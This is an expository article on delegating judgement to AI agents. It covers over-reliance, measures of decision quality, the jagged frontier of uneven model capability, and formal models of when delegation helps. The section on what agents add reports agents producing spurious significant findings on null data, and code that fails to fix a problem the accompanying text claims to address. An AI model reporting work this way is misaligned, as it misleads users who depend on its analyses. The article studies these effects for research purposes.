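# Delegating Judgement to AI Agents: Uneven Capability, Over-reliance and the Quality of Human Decisions

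## What delegating judgement means, and how decision quality is measured

Delegating judgement to an AI system means letting it make a choice, or do a piece of work, that a person would otherwise have done, whether or not someone checks it later. People have handed choices to autopilots and control systems for decades. Since late 2022 they have also handed them to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. More recently they have handed them to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with many steps and make choices along the way. Economists, psychologists and engineers who study delegation mostly want to know whether decisions get better or worse, and what happens to the skills of the people who used to make them.

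*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a typical case. A researcher wants to know how a minimum wage affects employment. She puts the data files in a folder, starts a coding agent (an agent that writes and runs its own programs) and types in her question. The agent inspects the data, tries some analyses, revises them and reports one estimate. Suppose she is an analyst at a labour ministry, preparing a recommendation. To answer her one question, the agent has to decide whether to study teenagers or adults, how to measure employment, which regions to compare, and how to word the advice, since the same estimate might be described as "a small loss of jobs" or "no clear effect". Such cases are no longer rare. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, surveyed 1,260 social scientists in early 2026 for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) and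 found that 20% had adopted coding agents in their work.

The analyst could have used the same system in other ways. Advice is AI output that people see before deciding for themselves, so she takes advice if she asks which age group to study, reads the answer and then chooses one. If she lets the agent run the analysis and reviews its code before sending anything on, she delegates with a check. If she forwards the report unread, or lets the agent file it, she delegates without a check. These categories blur in practice. Skimming the summary, for example, is barely a check if the summary omits the fact that the agent dropped the adults.

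People seem to treat consulting an AI differently from letting it act for them, at least when asked. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people choose among three AI advisers for a series of new tasks. Participants turned down all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so these figures measure stated willingness, not what people do with a working agent and a deadline.

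### Three quantities

"Decision quality" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to measure one and talk about another.

- Joint accuracy: how often the decision reached by a person using AI is correct.
- The person's own contribution: how much of that result depends on the person. The simplest gauge is joint accuracy minus the accuracy that the AI would have had alone.
- Unaided judgement: how well the person decides when the AI is not available. If it drops because the person has let a system do the work, the drop is called deskilling.

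An invented example shows how they can differ. An analyst makes 100 yes-or-no decisions on whether to extend a training programme, and somebody later establishes the right answer to each.

| | Agent alone | Analyst with agent | Her contribution | Analyst without agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she has the agent | – | – | – | 70 |
| First month with it | 85 | 86 | +1 | 70 |
| A year later | 90 | 90 | 0 | 60 |

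In the first month she overrules the agent eleven times, correcting six of its 15 errors and overturning five right answers, so together they get 86 right. A year later a better version of the agent gets 90 right, and she accepts all its answers. Her employer sees results climb from 70 to 86 to 90, but on a day when the agent is down, she gets 60 right.

It is tempting to say that she should have kept checking, but the arithmetic is less kind to her than that. Let *p* be the share of cases the agent gets right, *w* the share of its wrong outputs that she rejects, and *c* the share of its right outputs that she rejects. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one always yields the right one, so:

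joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

her contribution = (1 − *p*)*w* − *pc*

Her checking raises joint accuracy only when *w*/*c* is larger than *p*/(1 − *p*). In the first month she rejects 40% of wrong outputs and about 6% of right ones, a ratio of 6.8, which is above the threshold of 5.7. With the better agent the threshold rises to 9. If she had kept checking as before, the pair would have been right about 88.7% of the time, less than the 90% she gets by accepting every output. Judged by joint accuracy, she was right to stop. The harm appears only in her unaided judgement, and how much it matters depends on how often she will have to decide alone and whether anyone else would notice if the agent started to fail in a new way.

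### Three baselines

A claim that AI "helps" or "harms" a decision needs a baseline. The 2023 review *Explain To Decide* points out that we can't judge whether reliance was appropriate without knowing how accurate the person and the AI are separately. The three baselines are the person alone, the AI alone, and the better of the two.

The choice of baseline changes whether AI appears to help. If a second analyst also scores 70 alone and reaches 80 with the 85-point agent, their joint score is ten points above hers alone and five points below the agent's. On other work the order may be reversed. If she scores 85 alone and the agent scores 70, a joint score of 80 beats the agent but leaves her clients worse off than if she had worked alone. Complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, requires beating the third baseline. The analyst in the table did so by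 one point in her first month.

Measuring how working with AI affects a person's unaided judgement requires a separate comparison. A similar person who worked without AI over the same period is a better baseline than the person's own earlier score, because people also improve with practice and do worse when tired.

### Reliance, right and wrong

Researchers sort each case by whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its output, because a total such as 86 out of 100 does not show how the person reached it.

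| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance in which a person can tell right outputs from wrong ones and accepts only the right ones. Simply trusting the system more reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, and trusting it less does the reverse.

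The same people can make both errors. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes radiologists working with CheXpert, a system that reads scans. They often overrode its confident predictions, and they often gave up better predictions of their own for ones it had marked as uncertain. That is a bad pattern if the system's confidence was well calibrated. Calibration is the match between how confident a person or system is and how often they are right. Without it, a confidence score doesn't help the radiologist decide when to rely on a prediction.

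Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, is one cause of over-reliance. A person can also over-rely on a system after checking its output carefully but missing an error.

The table also omits what the person would have decided without the AI. Someone who would have made the same mistake alone is no worse off for accepting it from a machine. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore use finer measures that start from the answer a person gives before seeing the AI's. Relative AI-reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, counting only those where the person began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, counting only those where the person began right and the AI was wrong. Someone who follows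 every piece of advice scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

Both ratios depend on a first answer, which makes them hard to use in studies of agents. An analyst who receives a finished report may never have formed a view about teenagers and adults. To find out what the agent changed, an experimenter has to ask for her view before she sees the report, compare her with people who worked alone, or randomly vary what the agent favours.

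### When there is no single right answer

Many delegated choices have several defensible answers. To study the effects of the minimum wage, one competent economist would look at teenagers, because the minimum wage binds more of them, and another would look at adults, because more households depend on their earnings. Measuring accuracy can rule out indefensible answers, but it can't rank the defensible ones.

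Experimenters can still measure an agent's influence by picking at random which of two reasonable options it will favour. A person unaffected by the agent would choose its option about half the time. Zhang and Coston (2026) report in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that researchers at Anthropic did this with expert analysts, who followed the agent in 86% of choices. That figure is evidence about how much the analysts contributed, but it does not show that any of the resulting analyses was bad.

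Decision quality can also be judged by whether the choice fits the person's own aims. Park and colleagues used a 21-item questionnaire about values to work out which option each participant's values favoured in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often picked an adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite option (40% of selections). People can therefore want advice that goes against them, so agreement with the user is a poor substitute for accuracy here. The questionnaire is also a rough guide to what anyone would choose, and the researchers used it to construct the advisers, not to predict decisions.

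Once a model's purpose is fixed, some choices that look like matters of taste, such as what it should predict, have a right answer. Zhang and Coston's main example is a child-welfare hotline whose staff want to know which children would be at risk if nobody opened a case. The records include children whose families received help and children whose families did not. A model trained on all of them predicts risk under past practice rather than risk if no case is opened, so it will tend to rate as safe the children whom the help protected.

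### The jagged frontier

All this would be manageable if people could tell in advance which tasks an AI system does well. The jagged frontier is the irregular boundary between tasks where AI help improves results and tasks that seem similarly difficult but where it worsens them. The first kind of task is said to lie inside the frontier and the second kind outside it.

The phrase comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues released in September 2023 and that Organization Science published in March 2026. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts the experiment behind it, in which consultants with access to GPT-4 did better on one kind of assignment and worse on another. The 2023 paper defined the frontier by what the AI can do. Defining it by whether people get better results with the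 AI is slightly different, because a person may benefit from a system that often fails if the failures are easy to spot.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted a separate term, "jagged intelligence", on 25 July 2024 to describe how leading models could solve complex mathematical problems yet get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. His term describes the system, whereas Dell'Acqua's describes the tasks. ADS-L's *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a message to a mailing list about American English, sets the post beside the 2023 abstract and suggests that the paper inspired it, but this is the writer's guess. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that the unevenness misleads people because one skill is often a fair guide to neighbouring skills in a human being, but not in these systems. A manager who has watched a junior analyst handle a hard regression can safely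 hand over an easy table, but the same inference may fail with an agent.

### What older automation research had established

Concern about losing skills to machines long predates language models. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge looked at operators of industrial plants. Designers automate what they can, which leaves operators mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. People are poorly suited to both jobs, because attention to a display on which almost nothing happens fades within about half an hour, and manual skill decays without use. On the rare occasions when operators step in, they are out of practice and conditions are abnormal. One of her ironies is that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in operator training.

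Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in "Humans and Automation" (1997), supplied the terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which includes failing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting it, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is designers or managers automating a function without considering the people who have to work with it. Misuse and disuse correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance in the table above.

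These findings came largely from cockpits and control rooms, where a system does a known job and an instrument usually shows whether it has worked. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that Bainbridge's irony also applies to AI agents, though they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

### What agents add

Agents make more choices that the user doesn't see. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four current agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. At the usual threshold, a test planned in advance would give a "statistically significant" result on such data about 5% of the time. The agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. The request encouraged them to search for a result, so the rates would presumably be lower with a narrower instruction. But even without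 a leading prompt or any intent to deceive, an agent undermines the test if it looks at the data before choosing an analysis, and every line of its final report can still be accurate.

Disclosure does not always help either. In Zhang and Coston's child-welfare task, when the prompt gave no hint, the newest models they tested wrote code that dealt with the effect of past decisions in only 23% of responses. In another 57% of responses, the text acknowledged the problem but the code did not fix it. An analyst who read the explanation and skipped the code could easily have been reassured. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of responses across the models handled the problem correctly, so the remedy in this task was for a person to make those choices first.

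Agents also produce longer outputs. The talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents* contrasts them with autocomplete, where a programmer presses a key, looks at one suggestion and moves on. An agent produces plans, commands, intermediate results and pages of text faster than its user can read them, and then asks for permission to continue. Mitchell and colleagues call the result approval fatigue, in which users keep clicking yes and stop paying attention to what they approve. The volume can be large. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, the agents its employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees by August 2026.

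Agents can also act on their own. A bad recommendation has no effect until somebody follows it, but an agent may delete a file, send private data somewhere or make a payment before its user has read anything. The analyst at the ministry can check a draft report well enough after the agent has written it, but if the agent has already published the figures, that check comes too late.

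## How uneven AI capability is, and how well people predict the gaps

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, illustrates jagged intelligence with results in mathematics and clock reading. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the four-and-a-half-hour time limit. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model in March 2026 got 50.6% right, while people got 90.1%.

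The clock score belongs to a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which makes the comparison less direct. But individual models are uneven too. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9% on ClockBench, yet in March 2026 it led the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models answered better.

A model's performance can vary across tasks, across wordings of one task, or across repeated runs of the same prompt. The kind of variation affects how easily a manager can learn what to delegate. If an agent is bad at reading clocks, she can learn that and stop giving it those tasks. If it reads clocks well only when the request includes a certain phrase, she will take much longer to find that out. If it fails at random, she can learn only how often it fails.

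### Across tasks

ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 clock designs, 37 of which show impossible times that the model should reject. When the test came out in 2025, the best model scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Grok 4 rejected 63.3% of the clocks as invalid. When models misread a clock, they were typically one to three hours out, compared with three minutes for people. A person checking the output would catch many errors of that size if they knew roughly what time to expect.

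Newer models seem to have narrowed this gap, though the evidence is indirect. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude 5.5 model read the clocks in 1,799 computer-generated images in October 2026. The two models put 96.0% of the dials into the same category in the main study and 97.3% in a replication. These figures measure agreement between the models rather than accuracy, and the clocks were easier than ClockBench's. Cazzaniga asked where each hand pointed, not what time it was, and left out worn watches and dials without numerals after a trial produced rotated or unreadable dials. A month later, in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) chose GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to read clocks because of their ClockBench results. They still considered such models unreliable on precise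 geometry, and also checked the readings with a purpose-built clock-reading program and three human readers.

Similar weaknesses appear in other visual tasks. In *CueClash* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 600 questions about the three-dimensional relations between objects in a scene. It got 85.7% right from images, and 99.0% right when it received coordinates and numerical definitions instead. Part of the shortfall came from not knowing the thresholds that separate one answer from another, since stating them alongside the image raised the score to 93.2%.

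Gaps in capability also occur within professions. The AI Index reports scores between 60% and 90% in early 2026 on evaluations of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on a tax adviser's work, going through a client's records to find issues the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. Surge AI designed and ran this test itself, and counted an attempt as a pass only if it scored at least 95% on the marking scheme, a strict standard that an adviser's client might also demand. The two sets of scores are not on the same scale, but they suggest that a manager who has seen a model answer tax questions well should not infer that it can prepare a tax file.

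### Across wordings and settings

A fuller prompt made a large difference in the child-welfare task of section 1, and *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (July 2026) contains an even simpler case. The models had to report which way each of 61 optotypes (the symbols on an optician's chart) pointed. Through its programming interface, Claude scored 98.6% with a full prompt and 50.1% with a reduced one on the same charts. Anyone who had tried only one of the two prompts would have misjudged what Claude could do.

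The researchers also compared each model's fast mode with its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and found that the effect on accuracy varied by model. Thinking raised Grok's accuracy by 32.5 percentage points and Gemini's by 21.4, hardly changed Claude's, and lowered GPT's by 3.7.

It can be hard to guess which change to a prompt will help. Cazzaniga tested how well 20 current image generators could draw three clocks in one picture, showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Photographs in advertisements nearly always show watches at 10:10, which is presumably the source of most generators' tendency to draw that time. All three clocks were right in 34% of images when the prompt gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described in words where each hand should point, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding a drawing of the three dials to the same description raised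 this to 75%. A careful user would probably try the detailed description first, and it would not have helped. Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 drew 10:10 on every dial with both text-only prompts, but got all nine images right when given the drawing.

Rewording a problem can also reveal that a model depends on familiar terms. PlanBench tests planning by having models find a sequence of steps that reaches a goal, such as stacking blocks in a given order. GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 problems, adding up the AI Index's figures for eight kinds of problem. After researchers scrambled the descriptions to disguise their structure, it solved 152. DeepSeek R1 fell from 157 to 93. LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches through possible steps, solved 204 both times. Both language models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less affected by rewording.

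Finally, an agent's capability depends on its harness, the software that supplies the model's files and tools and manages what it retains from earlier steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives an example. The company's coding agent used to summarise earlier work whenever the model's working memory filled up, and the summary could leave out why a fix had failed. A new option lets the model keep notes and search the earlier conversation. The same model might therefore repeat a failed fix in one harness and avoid it in another. An agent's benchmark score measures the model and harness together, and users often have a different harness from the testers.

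### Across repeated runs

Most benchmarks report an average, which doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents each score 50%. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task on every run. If *pᵢ* is the chance of solving task *i* on one run, the usual score is the average of *pᵢ*, and the share of tasks that an agent solves *k* times in a row is the average of *pᵢᵏ*. For five runs, Agent A's share is still 50%, but Agent B's is about 3%. Someone who watches Agent A attempt a task once knows whether to delegate that task again, but seeing Agent B succeed once is almost no help in making that decision.

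Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, criticise testing one model on one run. Using 21 models and 16 benchmarks, they calculated the best accuracy achievable at each cost by generating several answers from several models and keeping the right one. According to their subtitle, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. But the calculation assumes an oracle that always recognises the right answer. In real use, the person or an automatic test would have to do this, so the missing performance is available only to people who can already tell good answers from bad ones.

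Agents can also fail late in a task. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* covers 30 programming tasks, with scores averaged over repeated runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 40.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37.3% and GPT-6 Astra solved 28.0%. With only 30 tasks, the margins of error are wide (24% to 56% for the leader), and each company's models ran in that company's own harness, so the ranking means little. Android Developers also record a completion rate, which measures how close each run came to a full solution even when it failed. Astra's was 82.2%. If a successful run counts as 100% complete, its failed runs were on average about 75% complete, and work in that state can look finished to someone who doesn't test it.

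METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures reliability against the length of a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, object that unsupervised work demands far better odds than that. They cite an analysis by Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit exponential decay. The idea is that an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, so that its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

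success rate = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. Setting the success rate to 80% gives *t* = 0.32*h*, and setting it to 99% gives *t* = 0.0145*h*. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, and a 99% horizon of under nine minutes. Margondai and colleagues put the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% one, so slightly worse than the formula implies. The nine minutes should not be taken literally. They extrapolate far from the data, and METR's tasks come chiefly from software and research engineering. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would also do better than the formula. Still, a "ten-hour" agent is clearly not one that can be left alone for ten hours. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends publishing the whole curve, with success rates for different task lengths, numbers of attempts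 and time budgets, instead of the single 50% figure.

### What people infer from one success

Gaps like these mislead only people who can't foresee them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people who have seen a model answer one question judge how likely it is to answer another correctly. They call the rule people follow in making this judgement the human generalization function.

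They worried that a better model can be worse to delegate to. Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. People who try the first model soon learn its limits, use it only for arithmetic and get right answers. People who see the second handle multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all three subjects. If they divide their questions evenly among the three, a third of the answers will be wrong, even though the second model can do everything the first can. But its users also get right answers in multivariable calculus, so whether they are worse off depends on how much a wrong answer harms them.

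To find out how people generalise, the researchers ran an online survey. Respondents saw a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get it right. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects such as law, history, arithmetic and logic puzzles. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't revise anything, which is reasonable, since knowing about a television sitcom is weak evidence of being good at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and concentrated on those. They collected 18,972 responses.

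People's revisions were fairly predictable. Given one response where the belief changed and one where it didn't, BERT would correctly tell which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. On BERT's estimates, people revise more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one, and a wrong answer to an easy question lowers their expectations of the model on hard ones. Such inferences can fail. Llama-2 70B, for instance, correctly worked out how much of an extra $100 in income a population would spend, but then got a short sum wrong. It also tracked three football players through a series of position swaps, but failed a nearly identical puzzle that asked about a different player.

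The last step compared these expectations with what eight models could really do. Let *b* be the person's belief that the model will get a question right, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers scored each belief as

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

and divided by the total weight, so that scores run from 0 to 1. The number *α* says how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. Someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses *α* from a wrong one should use the model only when *b* is above *α*/(1 + *α*). With *α* at 1 the threshold is 50%, and with *α* at 99 it is 99%, which might suit a question about a drug dose. These are the scores for four of the eight models, where higher is better:

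| Confidence required before using the model | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best of the eight models when errors mattered little, but worst when errors were very serious, behind the far weaker Alpaca. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, because people see them succeed and expect too much.

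The table does show the reversal, but it is small. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly people's average doubt that the model would answer those questions correctly. They would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance on questions it went on to fail, and Alpaca almost the same. Because the score is divided by the total weight, it does not reflect how much less often GPT-4 fails, and a user who asked both models the same questions would still see fewer errors from GPT-4. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates for 500 random pairs of questions, so they describe someone who has seen one answer from a model, not someone who has worked with it for months. Even with these limits, the results show that people gave better than even odds to questions the models would fail, and that the stronger model's failures were no easier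 for them to foresee.

Users also have to judge whether an agent's answer is right once they have it. In "What large language models know and what people think they know" (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. People overestimated how accurate the answers were, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to express more doubt where internal confidence was low, people overestimated accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

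That last result is encouraging because it suggests that part of the problem lies in how models phrase their answers, not in the people reading them. But changing the phrasing only helps if the model's internal confidence is well calibrated. The result also concerns single answers, whereas an agent's report may rest on fifty intermediate choices, and a statement of overall confidence gives the reader little help in deciding which ones to check.

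### Whether jaggedness is fading

There is a good case that these gaps are closing fast. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the AI Index reports average accuracy of 93% in 2025, compared with 81.2% for expert validators. On OSWorld, which tests agents on computer tasks, scores rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, was designed to be hard for models that rely on what they have seen before. Frontier systems scored under 5% when it came out in 2025, and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, set further records across a range of science evaluations. If scores keep rising on the tasks AI does badly, while scores on the tasks it does well are already near the maximum, its capability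 should become more even.

Benchmark scores would show some of that smoothing even if the models' abilities stayed just as uneven. No model can score above 100%, so once its best subjects reach the top, the gap between best and worst can only shrink. Benchmarks also cover only tasks that somebody thought to measure and could mark easily, and some of their questions are faulty. One review in the AI Index flagged up to 42% of the questions in a widely used mathematics test as invalid.

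Margondai and colleagues accept that AI has overtaken experts on many well-specified tasks, but argue that people keep an advantage in long-horizon reliability, novel problems, calibration, learning from few examples and physical action. Most of their evidence is from 2023 to 2025, and some of it is now weaker than the rest. On novel problems, they cite the early ARC-AGI-2 scores and the fact that systems were still far below people at the end of 2025. The February result badly weakens that argument. On calibration, they cite findings that models' stated confidence was 80% to 100% whether or not their answers were right, and that training tends to reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Training may well still have that effect, but the confidence measurements come from older models. Their claim about physical action is safer for now. According to the AI Index, robots had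 a success rate of 89.4% on a set of simulated manipulation tasks but only 12% on real household tasks.

The best current evidence of a lag is in reliability over long tasks. The Android and tax results come from the newest models, and both show agents failing most attempts at whole tasks while similar models do very well on separate questions. A strict pass mark accounts for some of this gap, but a person who delegates a whole job also applies a kind of pass mark when the software has to run or the tax return has to be right.

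"Taking Jaggedness Seriously" (2025), by Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives a reason to expect the gaps to last. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and code, but have no equally good method for work whose quality is hard to check. In "The Shape of AI" (2025), Ethan Mollick, who helped to run the consulting experiment behind the phrase "jagged frontier", puts more weight on bottlenecks. On his account, one weak ability can hold back a whole job that an AI could otherwise do, so capability on that job may stay low for a long time and then jump when developers fix the weakness. A benchmark for the whole job may give little warning of the jump.

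A gap in a model's ability that is closing can be as hard for someone deciding what to delegate as one that isn't. The best score on ClockBench, a clock-reading benchmark, rose from 13.3% at its launch to 50.6% in March 2026. By then, a user who had learned in 2025 never to trust a model with a clock was rejecting about as many right answers as wrong ones. A user who had just seen GPT-5.4 read one clock correctly still had little reason to trust it with the next. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this unpredictability as the central difficulty, arguing that a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use well if people can't tell where it is reliable, and that making the model larger may not remove the gaps.

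## Theoretical models of when delegation improves or worsens decisions

How good an AI must be to improve someone's decisions depends on how well that person decides alone and how well they can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The AI's average score measures neither of these, so it isn't enough to show whether the AI will help.

### A break-even formula

Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone and *a* the AI's accuracy. The person follows a share *r* of its right outputs and a share *w* of its wrong ones. (In the earlier formula for the analyst's contribution, *w* counted the wrong outputs she rejected.) If someone who rejects an output then decides as well as they would have alone,

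joint accuracy = *a*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*h*

The AI improves the person's decisions when this is larger than *h*, which happens when

*a* > *hw* / (*r* + *h*(*w* − *r*))

Using the AI improves a person's accuracy only when the AI's odds of being right, *a*/(1 − *a*), exceed the person's own odds, *h*/(1 − *h*), multiplied by *w*/*r*, where *w* and *r* are the rates at which the person follows wrong and right outputs. A person who follows both equally often therefore gains only from an AI that is more accurate than they are, while one who never follows a wrong output gains from any AI that is sometimes right.

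In one of the controlled experiments on wrong advice discussed later, people followed 92.7% of right outputs and 79.8% of wrong ones. At those rates, a person who is right half the time gains from any AI that is right more than 46% of the time, and a person who is right 84.5% of the time needs one that is right more than 82% of the time. Both thresholds are only a little below the person's own accuracy, because people who follow wrong outputs almost as often as right ones filter out few of the AI's errors. The same AI can therefore help a novice and harm an expert. One that is right 70% of the time would raise the first person's accuracy from 50% to about 70% and lower the second's from 84.5% to about 74%.

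These thresholds are illustrative rather than predictive, because the formula assumes that the person is equally likely to be right whether the AI is right or wrong. But cases that are hard for one are often hard for the other. If the two tend to fail on the same cases, they disagree less, so good filtering can help in fewer cases and the threshold rises towards *h*. If they tend to fail on different cases, the threshold falls further.

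The formula also assumes that people who know the answer follow wrong outputs as often as people who don't. An economist who has worked on minimum wages for ten years is presumably more likely to notice a bad estimate, in which case the formula overstates the harm. And it assumes the person has their own view to fall back on, which users of agents may not have.

### Uneven accuracy and uneven stakes

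The accuracy *a* is an average, so it does not show how much the agent's accuracy varies between tasks (the jagged frontier). Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time on four fifths of an analyst's tasks and 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, while the analyst is right 75% of the time on both kinds of task.

If she delegates everything, 82% of the results are right, compared with 75% if she does every task herself. If she could sort the tasks perfectly, keeping the hard fifth for herself, 91% would be right. If she assigns each task correctly with probability *s*, accuracy is 0.66 + 0.25*s*, so she needs to sort correctly 64% of the time to match delegating everything. The evidence on how people generalise from one answer to the next gives some reason to doubt that this is easy.

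Now suppose the hard tasks matter more, perhaps because the easy ones are routine tables and the hard ones determine what the ministry recommends. If each hard task matters ten times as much as an easy one, delegating everything scores 0.49 out of 1 when weighted by stakes, against 0.75 for the analyst alone and 0.81 for perfect sorting. Delegating everything falls behind the analyst once a hard task matters about 1.8 times as much as an easy one. An employer who looked only at the unweighted 82% would not see this.

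### Gans's model of jaggedness

In these examples, the AI's weak spots are assumed. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans derives them from how an AI's knowledge is spread, and works out when people should use a system whose weak spots they can't see.

Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a correct numerical answer, and the answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path on which nearby points have similar values and distant points can differ a lot. The AI knows the answer exactly at certain "knowledge points", scattered at random with an average density *λ*. Between two knowledge points it draws a straight line. In a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error at distance *d* from one end is

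error = *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*

This is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it reaches *X*/4. Its average over the gap is *X*/6, so longer gaps are worse both in the middle and on average.

Gans compares the gaps between knowledge points to the spans of a bridge. Suppose the spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who considers an average above 6 metres unsafe would be right to refuse to cross, even though the engineer's average is below that limit. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The effect is stronger when knowledge points are scattered at random, because the average gap is then 1/*λ* but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages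 2/*λ*.

The AI's value to a user is 1 − error/*q*, where *q* is the largest error the user can tolerate before doing better without the AI. A user's *q* is low when the stakes are high or checking takes a lot of effort. Users who can't see the error on a particular task have to decide based on the average error, 1/(3*λ*), so they should adopt the AI only if *q* is at least that large.

Gans also considers an ideal user who can see the local error and delegates only where it is below *q*. This user always gets some value from the AI, even when adopting it blindly would be a mistake. His formulas give the following values, on a scale where a system that never errs is worth 1.

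| Density of knowledge points | Tasks with more error than the user tolerates | Value of delegating everything | Value if the user sees the local error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold for blind adoption | 39% | 0 | 0.34 |
| Twice as dense | 12% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Four times as dense | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last two columns help explain when checking is worthwhile. Knowing where the AI is weak raises its value from zero to a third of the maximum at the threshold, but adds almost nothing at four times the density. Gans concludes that human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough, since people would not use a much worse one anyway.

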